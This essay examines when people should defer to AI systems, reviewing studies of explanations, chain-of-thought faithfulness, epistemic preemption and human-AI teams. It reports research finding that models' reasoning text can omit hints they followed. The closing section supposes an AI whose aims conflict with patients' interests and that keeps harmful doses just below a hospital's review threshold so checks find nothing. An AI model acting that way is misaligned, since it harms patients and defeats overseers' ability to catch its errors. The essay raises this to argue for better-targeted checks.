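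The machine video's one effect was that people who watched it agreed with fewer of Theta's self-contradictory answers (57%, compared with 62% for all participants). Explaining how an AI works may therefore make people more alert to contradictions. But half of those answers reached the right conclusion, so people who reject more of them don't necessarily catch more errors.

Using Theta also seems to have counteracted some of the companion video's effect. People who had watched the video rated language models' cognitive capacities lower if they had already answered the questions with Theta than if they hadn't. The difference was similar among people who had watched the tool video, but there was no reliable difference across all the groups combined. Seeing an AI make mistakes might therefore reduce an inflated view of its mind as well as confidence in its forecasts.

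### The word "superhuman"

None of these videos called AI superior to people. A US executive order of September 2026 came closer by telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) studies a similar label, examining how disclosing or concealing an AI's superhuman ability affects people's trust and sense of fairness. It includes an experiment in which 32 people played the strategy game StarCraft II against a professional-level AI, and it reports that the effects depend on people's expertise and the context. But the players received no advice from their AI opponent, so the experiment can't show whether the label makes people miss an adviser's mistakes.

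The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling AI "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she argues that AI systems lack consciousness, feeling, empathy and moral intelligence, and that solving problems faster does not make them more than human. She thinks the label hides the capacities that people value most in themselves and encourages them to devalue human agency, whether the speaker wants to sell AI or warn against it. She agrees with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that putting powerful but unreliable AI into critical infrastructure is dangerous, but thinks he can make that case without using the word.

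One reply is that "superhuman" usually means better than any person at a defined task. Chess programs have been superhuman in this sense for decades, and few people conclude that they have richer inner lives than we do. Vallor herself distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from being superhuman, so the disagreement is largely about what the word suggests when nobody names the task. She also writes that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI. This claim is less convincing now than in May 2024 because AI can do far more, but her point about consciousness and empathy doesn't depend on how many tasks it can do.

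Refusing to say that an AI outperforms people would have drawbacks too. Loconte and colleagues' participants made an accurate AI's judgements worse, and they might have done better if they had believed it was more accurate than they were. The pharmacist would learn more from a specific claim than from the word "superhuman". If she knows that the AI predicts drug levels better than pharmacists do when the patient's details are correct, she has reason to take its calculation seriously and to check the patient's weight. Vallor's concern that "superhuman" makes people value their own judgement less is plausible, but she supports it with argument rather than experiments.

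## Does seeing an AI's reasoning reduce deference?

In most experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, often including its wrong ones. The exceptions are mainly cases where an explanation made an error easy to see. If people defer to an AI because they can't follow it, explanations should reduce deference. A pharmacist who could see why the AI chose a dose, for example, could judge the reasons and reject bad ones.

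### What counts as an explanation

A description of how a system works applies to all of its outputs. The pharmacist might learn what data the AI was trained on, or see the formula it uses. An explanation can also give reasons for a single output, for example that the dose is low because this patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly. Software often produces such reasons after the AI has answered. A language model writes a *chain of thought*, or reasoning text, step by step before giving its answer, and this text often reads like a person thinking aloud.

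Language models generate text in small pieces, each depending on the text so far. Writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, lets a model do more computation and build on partial results, which improves its answers to hard problems. But these steps can help a model reach the right answer without describing how it did so. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

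One test of faithfulness is to plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C, and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its final answers. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it in 95.5% of its reasoning texts and 72.5% of its answers. These figures are approximate because they come from counting keywords. Many users never see the full reasoning text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries.

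Some reasoning text is genuine, however. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy questions that mainly required recall, they could predict the answer long before the text revealed it, so the model kept writing out "reasoning" after it had in effect settled on an answer. On hard questions, they found more genuine reasoning. The text changed direction almost only in responses where the internal activity also shifted substantially.

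An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on how its author thought of it. Similarly, if the pharmacist can verify every step of a dose calculation, it doesn't matter whether the AI used those steps to reach its answer. Faithfulness matters when she can't verify the steps and instead treats them as evidence that the AI worked carefully.

### Transparent models and empty reasons

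Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 people, some of whom could see a model's inner workings while others saw a black box that made the same predictions. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do, but no better at following it when it was right. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, which the researchers suspect was due to information overload.

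*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations of individual outputs from an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Some explanations persuade people without giving any real reason, for example by saying that an algorithm recommends a meal because it has processed the user's data. Researchers call these *placebic* explanations. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a review, mentions a study that found little difference in trust between real and placebic explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI, and another in which they increased trust only when people thought a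 human had written them. The same paper reports that people learning to solve chess puzzles did better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones. An explanation's content can therefore affect learning even when it has little effect on trust.

### Experiments with language models

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with answers from Theta, the fictitious AI also used in the experiment on companion videos. Half of the answers were wrong, and half came with an explanation.

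Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that they mostly couldn't solve. Each participant judged whether each of eight AI answers was correct. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw the answers with different accompanying material.

| Experiment | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
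|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (answers without source links) | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| | Full reasoning text | 75% | 54% |
| | Summary of the reasoning text | 66% | 51% |
| | Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| | Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. (People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

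Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text is persuasive but not informative, which is harsher than their numbers justify. Full reasoning text made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the share of correct judgements rose from 54% to 60%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation. Showing people arguments for and against an answer looks the most promising, but each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so chance could easily explain a seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted. Still, people who read the full reasoning behind wrong answers accepted more than half of them, which is worrying.

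*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) examines a situation more like the pharmacist's, in which a person knows something the AI doesn't. The researchers asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and decide on each candidate before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. In the second half, participants also saw a score for the candidate's personality fit, the most important of the three factors that determined the correct decision. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score.

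Participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions in the second half, compared with 81.3% for those who saw one line of reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw three. Knowing the personality score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning but by only 15.0 points with three lines. Part of this difference may be because participants who saw reasoning did slightly better in the first half, which left them less room to improve. The effect on agreement is small, at about four decisions in 100, but it occurred even though participants knew the AI lacked the most important fact. Longer reasoning was no more persuasive than shorter reasoning, so its length doesn't seem to have impressed people.

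In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. People followed the AI's predictions more often when given a neutrally worded explanation, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Explanations worded to be extremely persuasive increased reliance less than neutral ones did, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

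### Which errors do readers notice?

Explanations can also reveal errors. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so differences between the questions could have contributed to this gap.

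People are less likely to notice a missing step in an AI's reasoning than a contradiction or an invented detail. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgement of an illustrated social situation, along with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. They had planted errors in many of the reasoning texts. People reported an error in 69% of texts with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of sound texts, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses. Ordinary readers would probably notice fewer errors, because nobody would have asked them to look.

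Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined AI reasoning without planted mistakes. The pharmacist could read a clear, consistent argument for a dose without noticing that it never mentions another drug the patient takes. Confident wording might make this worse. In the experiment, words such as "definitely" and "obvious" lowered by about 40% the odds that people would report an error, but barely changed how much they agreed with the AI or said they trusted it.

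### The illusion of understanding

People who read an explanation may feel they understand more than they do. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. Yet the one-sided arguments had the least connection to how the AI worked, because a different AI model had written them afterwards to defend answers it had not produced.

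Confusion may have been a useful warning. People accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time when they found its reasoning text helpful, and only 36% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Yet their judgements were correct more often when they found the text unhelpful (67%) than when they found it helpful (56%). Perhaps the AI's reasoning was more muddled when its answer was wrong. If so, rewriting it as a smooth explanation could remove a clue that readers were using.

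A sense of understanding can also reduce people's desire to investigate further. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 65% of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote a follow-up question they wanted to ask. When the wrong answer came with an explanation, only 28% did, perhaps partly because the explanation had answered some of their questions.

Experts may have their own version of this problem. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) compared how computer science students and doctors judged explanations inside and outside their fields. Participants' trust depended on how faithful an explanation was to the model when the subject was outside their field, but on how well it matched what they already knew when the subject was inside it. A pharmacist might therefore trust an explanation that mentions kidney function because she would have mentioned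 it too, even if kidney function had little influence on the dose the AI recommended.

### Does reasoning text make an AI seem like a superior mind?

In the conceptual paper *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that links reasoning text to the belief that AI is superior, but they don't test it in an experiment. They argue that phrases such as "I revise that assumption" make a system look like something that thinks, and so could take over a difficult judgement. But appearing to have a mind isn't enough, since people have minds and we wouldn't ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. Lack and colleagues call human-likeness a "vehicle" for deference, but they think people defer because they also believe that the apparent mind knows more or reasons better than they do.

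In one study, an AI's explanations conflicted with known medical facts, and some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". As in the guru effect, they seem to have blamed their own ignorance when the problem was with the source.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning text makes an AI seem to have a mind. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression in an AI's dialogue made it seem conscious more than apparent knowledge did. Models trained to reason often produce text that looks self-reflective. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that they correct themselves in roughly 21–55% of responses, compared with 3–15% for similar models without that training. But in the survey, the same cue could make an AI seem more conscious to some people and less so to others.

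*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports an experiment that fits the idea that perceived superiority matters more than human-likeness. The researchers asked 410 US adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then showed them advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. When the advice contradicted their answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. Those who thought it more conscious did not switch more often, and those who credited it with more feelings switched slightly less. Similarly, the companion video described earlier made language models seem to have more of a mind but did not make people agree with Theta more often.

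This evidence is only correlational, and participants rated ChatGPT's intelligence without comparing it with their own. It is also unclear whether deference needs the "vehicle". Logg and colleagues' participants gave considerable weight to advice from algorithms that showed no reasoning and had no apparent personality. Before today's chatbots existed, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. A simpler theory is that people find a claim more believable when it comes with a reason, whether or not the reason sounds like human thought. Researchers could test the two theories by presenting the same steps as either first-person thinking or an impersonal calculation and comparing how many wrong answers people accept.

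Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking AI models for reasons. They point out that doctors can justifiably prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works if good trials show that it is effective, and they want similar evidence for AI. The pharmacist would learn more about the AI's general reliability from trials than from the reasons it gives, but a written calculation could still reveal a mistake about one patient.

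### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefits. They had people work with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze, and varied the effort and reward of engaging with the task. Explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions.

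Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI picks one of several exits from a maze, and that a person would need two minutes to check the answer by solving the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check in ten seconds whether the line crosses a wall. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, and the person would spend up to ten minutes to avoid a mistake, then a check is worth one minute on average. That is enough time to trace the route but not to solve the maze. If the AI instead gave a paragraph about how it searches mazes, this would not help, because the person still couldn't tell whether its route crosses a wall.

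This account explains many of the disappointing results. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems their participants couldn't check, so even a correct and complete solution gave them only limited help. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, no explanation could prove that a student would pass, because the available facts weren't enough to determine it. By contrast, anyone who divided 213 by 430 could see that Theta was wrong about Brazil.

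The same applies to a drug dose. Suppose a drug requires 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the AI recommends 770 milligrams. If the AI explains only that it considered the patient's weight, the pharmacist learns almost nothing. If it shows the calculation 5 × 154, she may notice that a slim patient can't weigh 154 kilograms and that someone probably entered the weight in pounds, in which case the dose should be about 350 milligrams. She can find the error in seconds without knowing how the AI works.

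People may prefer explanations that make errors harder to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six reasoning formats with 50 people and planted errors in some of the texts. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they found errors better with plain step-by-step text. With the preferred formats, they also mistook correct reasoning for errors more often, and they often trusted these formats highly but were reluctant to verify them.

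*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a system that splits reasoning into steps, each containing everything a reader needs to check it. This should make checking easier, and users rated the system as more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning text. But those ratings don't show that users caught more mistakes.

Even when checking is easier, people may not act on what they find. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that breaks an AI's answers about research papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the AI less when they used the tool, but many made few edits to the AI's text. They were short of time and had to learn an unfamiliar interface, so experienced users might do better.

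### What an explanation can and can't make comprehensible

Whether an explanation would help the pharmacist with the pages of modelling depends on why she can't follow them. If the notation is unfamiliar or steps are missing, a good explanation can fix that. If she could never have worked out the dose herself but can check a calculation, an explanation can give her what she needs to judge the answer, even though she still can't see how the AI works.

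If a clinician can't follow the modelling behind an AI's recommended dose, a fluent explanation may only make her feel that she has understood it. The explanation also can't show her how the AI reached the dose unless it is faithful, and she can't tell that by reading it. In both cases the AI seems less incomprehensible to her but remains opaque, so she may lose a reason to look for another check. And if the AI never received an important fact, such as a drug the patient started yesterday, even a clear and faithful explanation won't include it, and she can notice the omission only from what she knows about the patient.

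## When is it reasonable to defer to a superior AI?

Checking every output would waste much of the time that a good AI saves, and checking none would let every error through. Whether a particular check is worth making depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would find the error, *L* the loss that finding it would avoid, and *c* the cost of the check, including any delay. The check is worth making when

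p × d × L > c

Suppose an AI's recommendation has a 10% chance of being wrong. A check costs $20 and would find half of all errors, and each error found would save $1,000. The check saves 0.10 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $50 on average, which is more than it costs, so the overseer should make it. The table shows what happens if the AI becomes more accurate, or if its output becomes harder to follow.

| | p | d | Average loss without a check (p × L) | Value of the check (p × d × L) |
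|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.10 | 0.5 | $100 | $50 |
| More accurate AI | 0.01 | 0.5 | $10 | $5 |
| Output harder to follow | 0.10 | 0.05 | $100 | $5 |

Both changes make the $20 check a waste of money, but the overseer should respond to them differently. When the AI is more accurate, even a perfect check would be worth only $10, so the overseer can reasonably accept the output. When the output is harder to follow, errors still cost $100 per recommendation on average, so the overseer should look for a different check. One that finds half the errors would be worth $50.

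A superior AI is less likely to make an error, while an incomprehensible one makes errors harder to catch. Only superiority is a reason to check less. A pharmacist who struggles through several pages of an AI's modelling will probably miss a mistake in them, but she can still weigh the patient. If an error could kill someone, a check may be worth making even when an error is very unlikely and the check is very unlikely to catch it.

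Awe at a spectacular feat might make an AI seem less likely to err at an unrelated task, and someone who feels small beside the AI might underestimate their own ability to find its mistakes, though nobody appears to have measured either effect. Awe could also make an AI seem more likely to err, since people with low AI literacy in Tully and colleagues' research felt more awe at AI but thought it less capable. Records of past errors are a better guide than impressions, but they need to be long, because an AI that errs 3% of the time still has about a one in 20 chance of getting 100 cases in a row right.

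### Should an authority's judgement replace one's own?

Sometimes the pharmacist disagrees with the AI and has no good way to check which of them is right. She then has to decide what to believe. Philosophers have debated the same problem for human experts. Linda Zagzebski defends *preemption*, the view that a person who learns what an authority believes should adopt that belief and let it replace all their own reasons on the matter. According to *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016), she intends her argument to extend Joseph Raz's work on political authority, in which a legitimate command replaces a citizen's own reasons for acting.

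The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, summarises it, and its steps are roughly these:

1. The authority is right more often than I am on questions of this kind.
2. If I always adopt its answer, I will be right as often as it is.
3. If I weigh its answer against my own reasons, I will sometimes reject it, and when we disagree it is usually the one that is right.
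4. Weighing will therefore make me right less often than simply adopting its answer.
5. I want to be right as often as possible, so I should set my own reasons aside.

The third step is the weakest. Even if the authority is right in most disagreements, a person may still be able to tell when it is wrong. Suppose an AI would get 90 of 100 doses right and a pharmacist would get 80. If she overrules the AI only in the two cases where she can see that someone entered the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, and she corrects both doses, 92 patients get the right dose.

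Zagzebski can accept some exceptions to deference. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) recounts her example of a doctor who used to give sensible advice but now tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. Jäger also describes Thomas Grundmann's suggestion that people can test an authority without knowing the subject. They can notice that other authorities disagree, that the argument contains a logical mistake, or that the claim implies something false in another field.

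These exceptions considerably weaken the original view. A patient who rejects 4,000 pills because she knows the number is absurd has used her own reasons about the dose. A defender of preemption could reply that she used them only to judge the doctor, but the absurdity of the number seems to count against both the doctor and the dose.

Zagzebski also offers a general way to resolve conflicts among beliefs. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), she writes that our only test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything else in our minds. Critics object that there is more than one way to remove a conflict. A father could go on believing that his son survived a war, for example, by abandoning every belief that suggests otherwise. Zagzebski replies that he must resolve the conflict in the most conscientious way, which is sometimes obvious and sometimes not. This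 is a problem for people in awe of an AI, who might reflect sincerely and still settle every conflict in its favour.

Preemption also gives odd results when a person and an authority agree, as Jäger argued earlier in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). Suppose the pharmacist calculates a dose of 350 milligrams and then learns that the AI recommends the same dose. She should now be more confident than either calculation alone would make her, but under preemption she would discard her own calculation. *To preempt or not to preempt* argues against any general policy, whether always replacing our reasons with an authority's or always adding the two together.

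### Preemption applied to AI

Lange argues that some AI systems could count as epistemic authorities because they are much better placed than their users to answer certain questions correctly. *AI Preemptionism* is the view that a user should let such a system's output replace their own reasons. This view is in some ways more attractive than the same view about human experts, since an AI doesn't get tired and can improve much faster.

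Lange nevertheless rejects it, because he thinks that three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI:

- **Missing information.** An authority may not know something that the user knows. A user who is impressed by an AI's record and can't see how it works may assume that it has already taken everything into account.
- **Entrenchment.** People in a misguided community can learn to trust the wrong authorities. With a human expert, they may notice hesitation, inconsistency or bad logic. Lange argues that an AI offers fewer such warnings and can also shape what else its users read.
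- **Loss of reasons.** A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis ends up with no medical reasons for believing it.

The claim about warning signs fits older systems better than current chatbots, which often show reasoning text or a summary of it. Palod and colleagues' experiment suggested that muddled reasoning can be a useful warning. But the text may not reflect how the AI reached its answer, so it doesn't fully answer the objection.

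### AI output as one reason among others

Lange prefers a *total evidence* view, on which an AI's output is a strong reason that the user adds to their other reasons. In practice, the user defers to a reliable AI by default, but withholds or reconsiders that deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
2. There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error.
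3. A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The pharmacist who knows that her patient started another drug yesterday is in the fourth situation. Lange suggests that she could give the AI this information and ask again, or weigh it against the AI's conclusion herself.

One objection is that this differs less from preemption than it seems to. Outside the four situations, Lange's user simply defers, as Zagzebski's would, and Zagzebski also allows people to stop treating a source as an authority. The fourth situation is also hard to recognise when an AI is opaque, because the user has to guess what it took into account. A user who is too proud of her own judgement could find an overlooked reason in almost every case, which would bring back the problem preemption was supposed to solve.

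Lange acknowledges that the account is demanding. A system would need sustained accuracy, ongoing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of the exceptions applies. He thinks few current systems easily meet these conditions, though some medical imaging tools come close.

Part of the dispute disappears if the pharmacist uses her own judgement to decide when to check, rather than when to overrule. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the AI is right 90% of the time, the pharmacist is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are then both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%. They disagree in the remaining 26%, where the AI is right in 18% of all cases and the pharmacist in 8%.

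If she must choose between their answers when they disagree, she should pick the AI's, which is right in 18 of every 26 such cases, or 69%. Preemption is right about that choice. But their disagreement raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 10% to 31%, and she would miss this if she ignored her own view. With the earlier figures for d and L, a check is worth about $154 when they disagree and $14 when they agree. If it costs $20, she should check only when they disagree.

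Agreement between a pharmacist and an AI is stronger evidence that an answer is right when their errors are independent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and AI judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. The pharmacist should also form her own view before she sees the AI's.

### When human review lowers accuracy

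The rule for checking leaves out the harm done when a reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose the pharmacist wrongly overturns 5% of the AI's right answers, at a loss of $1,000 each. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, these mistakes cost 0.90 × 0.05 × 1,000 = $45 per case, which cancels most of the $50 benefit. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the benefit falls to $5 and the cost rises to $49.50, so the review does more harm than good even if the review itself is free.

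*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments comparing the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

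Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI, combining the two beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. They illustrate this with two tasks from the same set of experiments, on which the AI was equally accurate.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
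| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel review task, people would have done better with preemption, which means replacing their own judgment with the AI's. In the bird task, the AI was less accurate than the people, so it was no authority for them and the result is not a counterexample to preemption.

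These averages cover very different experiments. Most of the AI systems were older ones that sort things into categories, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2022–23 studies alone showed no overall loss or gain. But the same team has since found a similar pattern with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

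The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the team audited only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two sets of studies barely overlap, which makes the repeated result more convincing.

People and AI systems working together can outperform the AI alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), such teams answered 81.7% of questions correctly, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on each team and slightly more than a third for the people alone. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both of the AI answers people saw, so their contribution may have come largely from choosing well between the two.

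Another approach is to pool judgements instead of letting one person revise the AI's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than humans or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. This supports Lange's claim that a user's reasons can add something to a strong AI's output, but it doesn't show that an individual doctor knows when to overrule an AI.

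Dividing the work may help too. In the 2026 analysis, teams of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the experiments differed in other ways that could explain this. A pharmacist could confirm the patient's weight, kidney function and current drugs, where she has better information than the AI, and leave the modelling to it.

Human review of an AI's answers can be worthwhile even when it lowers average accuracy, because most accuracy scores count every error equally. For example, a reviewer might introduce five trivial errors but correct one that would have caused a death.

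### A large gap in medical diagnosis

A doctor may now have to work with an AI that is far more accurate than she is. In October 2026, Microsoft announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its MAI-DxO system had outperformed physicians at diagnosing 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the AI was right in 83% of them. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

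*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a benchmark in which an AI starts with a short case summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis. The AI then asks questions and orders tests until it is ready to give a final diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" program reveals results from the full case report, or makes up realistic ones for tests the report doesn't mention. A judge then scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or 5 counts as correct.

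If the errors of the AI and a physician with references were independent, the AI would be right and the physician wrong in about 53% of the complex cases, and the reverse would be true in about 6%. A physician who overruled the AI whenever they disagreed would therefore replace almost nine correct diagnoses with wrong ones for each error she corrected. She needs a much better reason to reject the AI's diagnosis than her own preference for a different one.

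But the AI was still wrong in 17% of these cases, so p is high for a decision where a mistake could mean the wrong treatment. An extra blood test or biopsy could be well worth doing. The doctor doesn't need to be better than the AI at diagnosis for a biopsy to help, because the chance that it reveals a mistake depends mostly on how accurate the biopsy is.

The study doesn't show how much human review would help or harm in a hospital. The cases were simulated, the physicians worked alone rather than in specialist teams, and nobody measured patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital to compare the AI's assessments of patients with those of physicians.

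### Checking without understanding

In mathematics, people can sometimes check an answer that none of them understands. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the AI system Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No human can read that much code, and two days later KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that nobody yet understood the proof.

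By then, the people who develop and use Lean had already certified the proof as correct. They used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before its release, and explained in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) how the proof met each one:

1. The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
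2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools confirmed this.
4. The proof is valid. Several independent checking programs accepted it, including two that come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

The checks did not depend on Claude's reputation, because the same programs would have tested an unknown amateur's proof in the same way. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results of many of them, including one that took an independently written program about 28 minutes. Sutherland ran them with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of AI models that had helped to find the proof. That could have been a weakness if everyone had relied on Sutherland's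 results, but many other people ran checks too.

In terms of the rule, d was close to 1 and c was small compared with the importance of the result. A check like that is worth making even if p is very low, so nobody had to decide how much to trust the AI. Mathematicians still had to understand the statement, because a correct proof of the wrong statement would have been useless. They also had to trust the checking programs, which are far smaller than the proof and don't change from one proof to the next.

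Most tasks have no such checker, because they lack an exact definition of a right answer or a mechanical way to test for one. Computer programs are an intermediate case, because a computer can verify that a program meets a written specification but not that the specification describes what people want. Weather forecasts have a clear right answer, but it arrives too late to help anyone decide whether to rely on today's forecast. A long record of past forecasts and their outcomes does give a good estimate of p.

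Software can confirm that a drug dose was calculated correctly and is below the permitted maximum, but it can't prove that the dose is the best one for the patient. Even the patient's recovery wouldn't prove that, since another dose might have worked better. Legal strategy, economic policy and moral advice are harder still to check, because experts disagree about what a good answer would be. If such advice is also hard to understand, we may not know p or d, and an AI's success in mathematics is a poor proxy for either.

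### Competence and aims

An AI may be very good at its task and still have aims that differ from its user's. Its developer might profit from certain answers, or its training might have rewarded answers that people liked over answers that were true. Jäger's account of epistemic authority allows for this by requiring an authority to be "able, and prepared" to help someone reach their goals, and an accuracy score is mainly evidence of ability.

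Different aims matter because they make errors cluster. Suppose an AI is wrong about 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions. If the errors are spread at random, p is 0.01 for every prescription, and each check is worth $5 at the earlier values of d and L. Now suppose the AI is still 99% accurate overall but favours its developer's drug, and all ten errors fall among the 50 prescriptions where a rival drug would be a serious alternative. In those cases p is 0.20 and each check is worth $100, while checking the other 950 is worth nothing.

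The errors may also fall where checks are weakest. If a hospital reviews only doses above the maximum in its reference book, an AI that errs at random will sometimes exceed the maximum, and staff will notice. But if an AI's aims conflict with the patient's interests and it knows enough about the hospital's rules, it could keep every harmful dose just below the maximum, and its record would look perfect because the review would find nothing.

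Past reliability is therefore weaker evidence about p than it would be for a system that simply makes mistakes. A good record shows that the AI gives right answers when its aims and the user's favour the same answer, or when it expects someone to check. It may be little evidence of how the AI will answer in a new situation where those aims conflict. The track-record argument for preemption has the same gap, because its second step assumes that an authority will be as reliable in the next case as it was in previous ones.

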